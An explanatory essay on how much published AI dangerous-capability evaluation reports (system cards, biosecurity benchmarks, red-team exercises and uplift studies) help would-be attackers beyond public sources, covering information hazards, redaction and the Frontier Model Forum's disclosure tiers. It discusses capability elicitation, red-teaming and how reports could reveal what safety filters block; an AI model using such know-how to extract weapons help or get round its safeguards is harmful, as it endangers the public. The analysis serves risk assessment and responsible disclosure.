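# How much published AI evaluation reports add to what malicious actors can already learn

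## What evaluation reports contain and what it means for them to add something

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can help with, or carry out, seriously harmful tasks, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer networks. The companies that build the most capable AI models run these tests before releasing a new model, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Many of these testers publish evaluation reports, which describe what they did and what they found. A report may be a scientific paper, the release of a new question set, an institute's write-up or a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

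Anyone can read these reports, including people who want to do the kind of harm the tests are about. People disagree about how much the reports help malicious readers. The answer depends on what those readers could already learn from journals, textbooks, online forums and the AI models themselves.

### Why developers test and publish

Nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a shared research agenda, notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Developers have also committed to testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and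 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Developers use the results when making decisions about release. OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework v2* that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, and that the systems it expected next would need safeguards it could rely on. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

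McCaslin and colleagues argue for publishing evaluation reports because governments and outside experts need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They cite Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's handling of safety data on the drug Vioxx as cases where companies backed misleading claims with flawed or selective evidence.

Evaluation reports have no fixed format. Google issued a 14-page model card for its Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that he often met scores he had no way to interpret. Outside evaluators tend to publish shorter reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 and posted a short summary with a link to a longer technical report.

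### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to different models, usually with automatic grading. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, the test-taker must identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it, against 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Scores depend a good deal on format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% on an early version of this test when they had to pick one right answer. When SecureBio later required them to pick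 every right answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a real difference that did not show up in the easier format.

Benchmarks are popular because they are cheap. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a good-sized trial with human participants. It also acknowledges that the link between benchmark scores and real harm is poorly understood. A low score is more informative than a high one, since a model that lacks the knowledge can hardly provide it, but only if the testers did proper elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

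In red-teaming, people (often specialists) work with the model over many exchanges and try to get harmful help out of it. In some exercises, expert teams work through a set scenario with the model's assistance. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, quotes the results of one such exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, taken from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, yet no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15-day figure is a guess about how long the work would have taken without the model, and many exercises lack even that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with an ordinary web search.

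A human uplift study supplies that baseline by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only other sources. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The groups were small, and a written plan is far from a working weapon. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared. SecureBio judges that only one uplift study so far, a laboratory trial by Active Site, has been large enough to provide much evidence.

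### The parts of a report that a misuser might want

Most of a system card is useless to an attacker, but six parts could help: the description of how harm might occur, the tasks, the scoring rubric, the elicitation methods, the scores, and the explanation of the model's failures.

A threat model, as evaluators use the term, is an account of how harm might occur. It names a type of actor, a route to harm and the AI ability that would matter. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 lacks the necessary laboratory technique. Readers of such a passage learn which obstacle the specialists take seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on biological and chemical threat modeling.

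The tasks show which skills the testers think matter. The rubric lists what a good answer must contain, so it is the closest thing in a report to an answer key. Developers have disclosed little about either. Reed and colleagues reviewed the system cards of three leading models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and found no example questions from any chemical or biological benchmark. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in such general terms that the reviewers could not tell whether it tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

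More recent descriptions can be more detailed without giving much away. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. From this, a reader learns where the questions came from and what form they take. McCaslin and colleagues want one sample question per test, but they let the developer redact dangerous content, and their own example omits the organism and all the procedural steps. By contrast, a whole collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats was awaiting a hazard review before release, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

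A description of how evaluators elicited a model's capabilities is in effect advice on getting the most from the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out methods for eliciting more of a system's dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined gave full elicitation details.

Scores let readers compare models. Deciding whether to publish explanations of a model's failures is harder, because the verdict often rests on them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's finding that the model could not substitute for the rare expertise behind a novel weapon. It found that most of the case rested on the model's failures in red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated technical advice. Outsiders would have little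 to check if Anthropic left those failures out, but including them shows would-be misusers where not to trust the model.

That is an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) already lists the spread of dangerous capabilities among the hazards of conducting and reporting evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of what should stay out of a report: detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on accomplishing critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where it "is not widely known". Only the pathogen example has that condition, so the other two seem to cover detailed information even if it is already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sorts the parts of a report into public, restricted and private tiers, adds the "attention hazard", where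 a report may do harm by making people aware of a possibility, even if it contains no secret.

### Uplift from a model and uplift from a report

A report adds something if it provides counterfactual uplift, meaning that it raises an actor's chance of success above what it would have been without the report. Without the report, the actor would still have the public baseline, which is everything already within reach, including the literature, textbooks, forums, search engines and available AI models.

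*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label on the grounds that the word presupposes an improvement the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero, and a source that misleads its reader can make it negative. Uplift is also always relative to a particular user. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that sets its limit at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The limit concerns uplift to a non-expert for weapons and to a moderately skilled person for cyberattacks. The policy does not define "material".

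Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, $U$, of what people achieve with the model to what they achieve without it. If they achieve nothing without it, $U$ is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning flag. A ratio has the drawback that a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 looks the same as a rise from 10% to 50%, so a plain difference is easier to reason with here. Let $p$ be a given actor's chance of success, $B$ the public sources other than the model, $M$ the model and $R$ the report about it. Then

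$$\text{uplift from the model} = p(B+M) - p(B)$$

$$\text{uplift from the report} = p(B+M+R) - p(B+M)$$

People often confuse the uplift from a model with the uplift from a report about it. A system card might record a large uplift from the model and itself add nothing, because once the model is released, anyone can ask it directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies include three conditions (people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI), but nobody in any of them reads the report, so even a well-run study of this kind estimates only the uplift from the model.

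A report that is useless on its own may still help a person who has the model, for instance by explaining how to prompt it well. The testers' $M$ also often differs from the public's. SecureBio worked partly with versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked some or all of the safeguards, and it left refused questions out of its benchmark scores, so those scores overstate the help that an ordinary user would get.

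As a harmless example with invented figures, suppose a laboratory publishes a test of whether a model can help beginners repair a small petrol engine that will not start. With manuals, forums and a search engine, 20 beginners in 100 succeed. When they also have the model, 50 succeed, and when they have the published report as well, 52 do. The uplift is 30 percentage points from the model and 2 from the report.

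The report's rubric awards marks for checking the fuel, then the spark, then the air supply. This is sound advice that will help a beginner who follows it, but every repair manual has it, so the rubric gives almost no uplift to anyone with a manual. The report also records that the model got 61 of 100 fault-finding questions right. That figure is unique to the report, but it doesn't help anyone start an engine.

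A passage adds something only if it is both useful and unique, which is why RAND, an American research institute, filters information by those two criteria. The engine report might have one such passage. Suppose the laboratory explains that most of the beginners who failed had found the right fault, but then put a gasket back the wrong way round because they didn't think to ask the model about it. If no forum mentions this, the next beginner who reads the report has a better chance of success, though a trained mechanic would learn nothing from it. The two extra successes in 100 probably come from that passage.

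People disagree about how many passages in evaluation reports on weapons and cyberattacks could help malicious actors, and about who could use them. Some think the reports add almost nothing, because anything useful in them is already in the literature or available from the models. Others think the reports add something that scattered sources lack, because experts have picked out what matters, put it in one place and tested it. Still others think the answer depends on the reader, since a small group with some training and money might learn from a page that a novice couldn't understand and a government laboratory wouldn't need.

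## The case that evaluation reports add almost nothing

Nobody seems to have argued at length that evaluation reports themselves are useless to people who want to cause harm. A skeptic has to build the case from debates about whether AI models help attackers and whether scientists should publish findings that others could misuse.

Skeptics have made a similar case about the models themselves. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies then available and concluded that language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. They quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which took the same view in January 2024 because models offered no information that people couldn't find online. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) likewise argues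 that texts, research papers and websites already contain most of the useful information.

These verdicts are about models from 2024 and earlier, and some later trials suggest the opposite. But if a model that answers follow-up questions adds little to what people can find on the internet, a fixed document made up largely of scores and test descriptions should add even less.

### Where the questions come from

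*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to making the skeptical claim about an actual evaluation release. Li, Pan and colleagues published online, for anyone to use, all 4,157 of their multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They judged that the areas of biology they covered were "unlikely to cause significant additional risk".

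Their reason was mostly that the material was already public. They took the questions about past biological attacks from information available online, and the questions about research that makes pathogens more dangerous from published papers. They thought a person with little skill could find most of what the laboratory questions cover through ordinary online sources. They also avoided asking directly about the most dangerous knowledge, and asked instead about things that come before it, lie close to it or form one component of it. They reasoned that a model that knows these things probably knows the rest.

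Other tests also start from public material. To make the ProtocolQA question set, the research organisation FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory protocols, which the model has to find. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that a real attacker could just read the correct protocol. They meant this as a criticism of the test, but it also implies that an attacker would gain very little from seeing the questions.

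This argument doesn't cover every test. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions that were meant to be impossible to answer with a web search, and many of them require tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by practice. For tests like this one, the skeptic has to rely on testers keeping the sensitive questions out of their reports.

### What testers remove before they publish

Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question that seemed sensitive, then dropped every flagged question. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the set against American export controls. In all, the team removed 122 biosecurity questions.

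The team then gave the 122 questions to two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Both did about as well as they had on the published biology questions, where they scored 65.5% and 76.3%. So by early 2024, free models could already pick the right answer to most of the questions that experts thought too sensitive to publish. This is fairly good evidence for the skeptic, though picking one of four answers is much easier than producing the answer unprompted, and random guessing would score 25%. The same 122 questions also count against the claim that tests contain only harmless public material, since experts found material in a draft that they didn't want to publish.

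Studies with human participants get similar treatment. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studies how much models help people with little biology training, leaves out all operational detail and reports only aggregated results. It still concedes an attention hazard, because readers learn that a model can stand in for expertise that used to be a barrier.

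Evaluation reports often contain nothing dangerous to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore test harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. A report on such a study can't leak the steps for making a weapon, because nobody in the study carried them out.

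McCaslin and colleagues propose that when testers withhold details from a report, the developer show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about them in the report. This gives outsiders some reason to trust the result without showing attackers how the developer got it.

The argument that editing makes reports safe applies only to carefully edited reports. Fuller reports might not be safe, and evaluators face pressure to publish them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. It acknowledges that these are more likely than summaries to expose vulnerabilities, and that redactions may remove the information readers need to check a conclusion.

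### Whether secrecy is a sign of danger

Developers leave a lot out of their reports, but Ho and Berg's review, which Epoch AI published in June 2025, suggests that this is weak evidence that the omitted material would be useful to attackers.

A review of eight developers' biological evaluations found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently released no information about whether they had run any. The other four had released some, but often in too little detail for a reader to know what the tests measured.

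Ho and Berg's best example is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic said it would see a significant additional risk if people with the model scored five times as high as people with only the internet. But the internet-only group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Either scores could go above 100% or the threshold was impossible to reach, and the system card didn't give the range of possible scores. It's hard to see how knowing the maximum score on a test would help anyone build a weapon.

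Ho and Berg accept that developers probably have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the grading rubric. They conclude only that avoiding hazards is "unlikely to be the full story". They also list missing details about elicitation and the red-teamers. For example, OpenAI didn't specify whether the people who red-teamed the biological safeguards on o3 and o4-mini were experts.

Reed and colleagues found an omission that is even harder to explain as a precaution. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test but not the score of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had included in their reports. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart for all six tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test.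 An attacker would have learned nothing new from the missing scores, but they would have made the model look more capable to everyone else.

Developers also leave out their reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that OpenAI did not explain why it judged o3 not to have dangerous capabilities even though the model matched or beat human experts on most of its biological tests.

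Developers may have many other motives for leaving things out. Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and that developers may worry about test questions ending up in later models' training data. Ho and Berg note that a developer has an incentive to underreport biological capabilities, since a worrying result creates extra safety work. McCaslin and colleagues mention that developers produce these documents on tight commercial schedules.

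So an omission from a report is only weak evidence that the missing material is dangerous, and it isn't evidence that the material is harmless. People disagree about some of what is left out. Ho and Berg count elicitation details among the omissions that seem harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, is more cautious. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* says that many experts wanted to publish such details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier.

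### Scores, instructions and better sources

Most of the numbers in an evaluation report are scores, and as the engine example showed, a score doesn't include instructions for doing the task. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, gives little detail about its biological and chemical tests. It names the tests, some public and some private, and gives results that combine repeated runs of each.

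An attacker can't even conclude from a high score that the model would be much help. Li and colleagues warn that a model may contain many separate facts and still lack the reasoning ability to put them together in the right order. Ho and Berg, who had good reason to read the system cards closely, often couldn't work out what a result meant, and a malicious reader would have the same problem.

Peppin and colleagues point out that information is only an early stage of a biological attack, so an attacker who found usable biology in a report would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Textbooks and review articles are also better sources for learning a technique than a system card, because they are written to teach. RAND tested a version of this argument in 2004 on maps that American government agencies had made public.

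*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that anyone who claims a model is dangerous should show its marginal risk, meaning how much it helps malicious actors beyond what they could already do with other sources. The paper faults a 2023 biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues for making no comparison with information widely available on the internet.

No one appears to have run an experiment in which some people get an evaluation report and others don't, so neither the critics' claim that publishing reports helps attackers nor the skeptics' claim that reports add almost nothing has been proven. The arguments about scores and better sources make the skeptics' claim plausible for most pages of most reports. They are weaker for the pages on threat models and on how a model fails, because that material is neither scores nor textbook biology.

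### "Someone else will publish it"

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, its text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version. They wanted to show that holding the model back was pointless because a malicious person could easily do the same.

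*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses this case and calls the idea behind it "counterfactual possession", meaning that an attacker would have the knowledge even if the researchers had not published it. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in another group's publication.

Researchers often defend a decision to publish by arguing that keeping quiet achieves very little if another group will release the same thing next month. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this consideration and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

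Suppose five laboratories each have the same hazardous finding, and each expects the other four to publish it. Each correctly reasons that its own silence would change nothing, so all five publish, although none of them may have wanted the finding to become public. If all five had followed a rule against publishing, it would have stayed private.

The reply works well for evaluation reports because only a few companies build the most capable models, which makes a common rule feasible. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already discussed one. It also isn't obvious that someone else would publish. Half of the developers in Epoch AI's review had published nothing about biological evaluations, and nobody outside a company can test its unreleased models, or versions without safeguards, unless the company allows it. The argument is more convincing for a public benchmark and a model already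 on sale, since anyone can run the test and post the score.

Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to disregard a related excuse, that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Their reply seems weaker here, because a field can agree not to publish new findings but can't take back what is already in textbooks, and a report that repeats a textbook adds nothing. Their rule still matters if each report adds a small amount. A reviewer who looks at reports one at a time might find each one harmless, even if an attacker could learn a lot from all of them together.

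Shevlane and Dafoe are also wary of the argument from independent discovery. They warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors". A government with its own AI researchers may be able to work out what a paper contains, but many others could not.

### The two-way argument

The skeptic's neatest argument applies to any report, regardless of its details. If a model adds little to public sources, attackers mostly learn from a report about it that the model won't help them. If the model adds a lot, an attacker will use the model instead of a report about it, because the model can answer the attacker's own questions and help when something goes wrong. In the notation of the previous section, $p(B+M+R)$ is about the same as $p(B+M)$ in both cases.

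Developers and their advisers accept parts of this. Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) predicts that people who want to build weapons will turn to AI, just as they moved from printed manuals to the internet. It also reports that people with Claude 4 models wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. That result counts against the skeptics of 2024, but it fits the second half of the two-way argument because it gives attackers a reason to prefer the model.

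The second half of the argument has a gap, however, because models can refuse to provide information that anyone could read in a report. Anthropic runs automatic filters on its most capable models that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. The people in its trial used a version without safeguards. An attacker can't simply ask the public version for the same help, so a report that quoted the unprotected model's best answers would reveal what the filters are meant to block. A well-edited report won't quote them, but then it is safe because of the editing. The gap is smaller when an open-weight model of similar ability is available, because its developer can't control how people use it after they download it.

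Another problem with this argument is that some facts about models appear only in reports. Asking a model about virology is a poor way to find out how often it gets virology wrong, whether a rival model is better, or how much further training would improve it. Evaluators spend a lot of money to find these things out. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a named model's specific vulnerabilities private until the developer has fixed them or a set time has passed, such as 12 months. It also advises against drawing attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have poor safeguards.

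The forum's brief differs most from the two-way argument in how it treats the most capable models. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the brief allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall risk level. The two-way argument implies that publishing should do no harm in this case, because attackers will use the model instead of the report. But attackers can use both, and advice on prompting is most useful to someone who already has a capable model.

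The first half of the argument also assumes that a report on a weak model contains nothing else. But specialists write the threat model and the rubric, which are just as informative when the model scores badly. In the engine example, the warning about the gasket would help the next beginner just as much if the model had been useless.

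## The case that reports add something scattered sources lack

People who are more cautious about publication think a report can help an attacker even if every fact in it is already public. The scientific literature includes a huge amount of irrelevant, outdated and mistaken material, so an attacker using it has to work out which parts matter, which to trust and how they fit together. The specialists who write evaluation reports do some of that work.

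Much of the reasoning behind this view comes from biology. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) agree with skeptics that information is highly risky only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. But they compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be an experimental result, but it may also be tacit knowledge or an innovation with many uses.

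### Selection

There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for one that is likely to work. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, argues that pointing out the most potent options makes the search much easier, even if all of them are already published.

In the petrol engine example, suppose a forum lists 60 possible reasons why the engine won't start, only one is right, and each takes ten minutes to check. Someone who checks $n$ possibilities in random order needs $(n+1)/2$ checks on average, so 60 possibilities take 30.5 checks, or about five hours. If the laboratory's report narrows the list to five causes and the right one is among them, the average falls to three checks, or half an hour. The report saves the beginner about four and a half hours, even though every cause in it was already on the forum.

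Evaluation reports contain this kind of selection, since each test exists only because somebody decided that a skill matters. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain that decision for every test. In their sample text, a developer justifies a laboratory troubleshooting test by saying that its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step that takes highly specific knowledge.

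How much this helps depends on the shortlist the attacker already had. If a repair manual narrows the 60 causes to six, the report's list of five saves only five minutes on average. The sample text is also very general. Anyone who has worked in a laboratory already knows that experiments go wrong and are hard to fix. A report's shortlist is valuable only if the report is specific and no equally good shortlist exists elsewhere.

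### Validation

An attacker who finds a claim on a forum often can't tell whether it is true, and checking it may take money and equipment or attract attention. Evaluators pay specialists to do this kind of checking. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe how the testers created the grading criteria and controlled their quality, for example through independent review of the answer key. Readers of such a report have good reason to trust any sample answer it includes.

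Validation can also help an attacker persuade other people. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of a scammer who sees that voice cloning would be useful but has to convince a superior that it is worth the cost. A compelling argument from an authoritative third party would help. A government institute's finding that a model outperforms specialists might similarly help someone persuade a group to rely on AI.

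A skeptic can reply that graders usually check answers against expert opinion, which doesn't prove that the procedure works. One exception is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, in which a laboratory robot ran scripts that an OpenAI model had written for joining pieces of DNA. All three attempts succeeded. But the technique is routine, and the researchers had given the model the instructions from a commercial kit, so the only new finding was that the model could write the scripts.

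### Assembly

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that each seem harmless are harmful in combination. Evaluators sometimes combine pieces on purpose. Liu and colleagues recommend that each task in a benchmark correspond to a step on a path to harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model could manage the whole path. A list of tasks chosen this way is also a rough outline of the path.

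An outline is a long way from a plan, however, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks don't cover every step.

Their benchmark also shows that the claim "it's all public" has to be checked item by item. They describe the capabilities they test as publicly documented, but elsewhere in the paper they say that one of the three tasks has no published protocol. Of the three, that task comes closest to the hardest part of the problem. The case supports both sides, because the draft contained something that scattered sources lacked, but they withheld the task's prompt from the published version.

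### Direction

A report may also influence which kind of attack someone considers. Bostrom warns that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that such weapons were simple to produce.

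Al-Zawahiri was describing a general alarm, though, which is now much harder to miss. Many AI companies describe the threats that worry them most in their public safety policies, so one more report that mentions biological weapons can't raise awareness much. As Bostrom would argue, further discussion can probably still make a public idea more salient, but the thousandth mention presumably matters less than the first. A report is more likely to give malicious actors direction if it identifies something narrower, such as a neglected subfield in which models are unexpectedly good.

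Secrecy can also show malicious actors where to look. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a developer publishes a sample question with one step blacked out, readers learn which step the developer thought was dangerous. Withholding the whole question would avoid this, but then outsiders could not judge the test.

### Facts with no earlier public source

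Facts that evaluators discover themselves are an exception to the skeptic's claim that attackers could find the same information elsewhere. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* raised this concern early, in 2023, when it listed four kinds of hazardous information that evaluations may spread: results, datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models.

An evaluation result can be hazardous even if it includes no instructions. The paper repeats the observation that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Similarly, a government might start a weapons program because evaluators showed that a model can do something new and harmful.

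A less dramatic result can also help someone plan. Liu and colleagues gave their three tasks to biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, who spent a total of 175 hours on them. Every model tested did better than the median expert on all three tasks. A group that can't recruit a specialist learns from this that a model might do part of the specialist's job. Lewis and colleagues consider information particularly hazardous when it can replace a resource that the attacker lacks.

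Liu and colleagues also show how often each of the eight models refused each task. This might help a malicious actor choose a model, although anyone could learn much the same by sending similar requests to all eight.

Datasets are a different kind of hazard because developers can use them to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. With enough hard questions and expert answers, someone could train an open-weight model to answer similar questions. A scoring tool carries a related risk. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a misuser could use the scorer from their biosecurity benchmark to select harmful outputs. They made their code public but restricted access to the prompts. Only two of the 107 evaluations in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another biosecurity benchmark, are public.

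These restrictions may protect less than they seem to. Quan and colleagues' benchmark has 631 prompts, far less text than the biology papers anyone can already use to train a model. If testers wrote their questions from those papers, the papers are probably the better training material. The concern is more serious for questions about tacit knowledge, because the answers may not be written down anywhere else.

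*Model evaluation for extreme risks* also recommends caution about elicitation techniques, especially if they took creativity, expert knowledge or lengthy experimentation to develop. An attacker could try the same techniques on similar models, including ones the evaluators never tested. People who use AI models for ordinary work constantly publish advice on prompting and fine-tuning, so a report that says only "we gave the model tools and several attempts" adds nothing to what is already public. A detailed account of what finally made a model good at a dangerous task might add something.

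A trained model is a hazard when evaluators have deliberately made it more dangerous in order to study it. The paper treats this hazard as more concerning when making the model more dangerous takes original research than when evaluators just follow standard methods. A report can describe the experiment without including the model, so this hazard is the easiest to avoid.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

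The Frontier Model Forum has the most detailed published scheme for deciding which parts of a biological evaluation to make public. Its precautionary rule is that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard.

| Who may see it | What the tier contains |
| --- | --- |
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, safe or redacted example tasks, main findings, limitations |
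| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods |
| Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities of a model, training data, private datasets |

The forum makes many of these placements conditional on the results. It would publish public benchmark methods in full, but it wants the in-depth methods of human uplift studies kept within trusted networks or private. When the potential harm is very large, it wants fully specified threat models kept mostly private, even from trusted readers.

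The forum justifies the middle tier by citing information and attention hazards in general, but the four kinds of added value help explain it. A full threat model combines selection with direction, because it identifies a route to harm and the obstacle that matters most. An uplift study's detailed methods may show how experts divided a dangerous project into stages and what they counted as success at each one.

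McCaslin and colleagues want more of this published, including at least an outline of each threat model. The two proposals may differ less than they seem to, because the forum objects to "fully specified" threat models without defining the term. The example with a small group and $15,000 would satisfy McCaslin and colleagues and is probably too vague to count as fully specified. The disagreement about elicitation is clearer. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive, but they still ask developers to describe their elicitation techniques in detail.

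The tiers are good evidence of what developers are willing to publish but weaker evidence of what would help an attacker. The forum calls its thinking preliminary and acknowledges that some material is in the restricted tiers because it is proprietary.

### The asymmetry argument

Cautious people can argue that even a small probability of a report enabling serious harm may matter, because publication can't be undone and the worst outcome is very large. If publishing a report has a probability $q$ of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, and the catastrophe would kill $H$ people, the expected number of deaths is $qH$. With invented figures of one in a million for $q$ and 10 million for $H$, a single report would cause 10 expected deaths.

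Lewis and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Ovadya and Whittlestone compare growing access to a technology to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. A developer can withhold a passage and publish it later, but it can't take the passage back after publishing it.

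Disclosing information early can add risk even if it would come out anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and that will become widely known in 10 years if nobody discloses it sooner. Disclosing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, which would raise its contribution by half, from 5% to 7.5% of the original total. They describe this as adding 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk of a catastrophe, but it is a relative increase of 2.5%, so a 10% risk would become 10.25%. That is still a large effect for one disclosure, but few evaluation reports contain anything like a new weapon design.

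The skeptic's best answer is that publishing can also prevent catastrophes. If a report leads to better safeguards that lower the probability of the same catastrophe by $r$, publishing it saves an expected $(r-q)H$ lives. A larger $H$ makes the decision more important, but it doesn't affect whether $r$ is greater than $q$. If $r$ is two in a million in the example above, publication saves 10 lives on average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* defends its own publication this way, arguing that concealing the result would make it harder to develop safeguards and training. Lewis and colleagues also say that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and providing it is the main purpose of an evaluation report.

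Nobody has measured $q$ or $r$ for any report. A reviewer who thinks a risk is tiny has no good way to tell one in a million from one in a billion, and the second figure would reduce the expected deaths in the example from 10 to 0.01. So the argument is a reason to look carefully at passages that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, but it can't show that a given passage is too dangerous to publish.

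Secrecy can have irreversible effects too. McCaslin and colleagues consider good reporting especially important for open-weight models, because developers often can't reverse a decision to release one. If outsiders never see the evidence that a model is dangerous, they can't object to its release in time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers an option in which evaluators announce that a review took place but publish no findings. It warns that outsiders would then have no basis for judging whether the developer had dealt with any problems.

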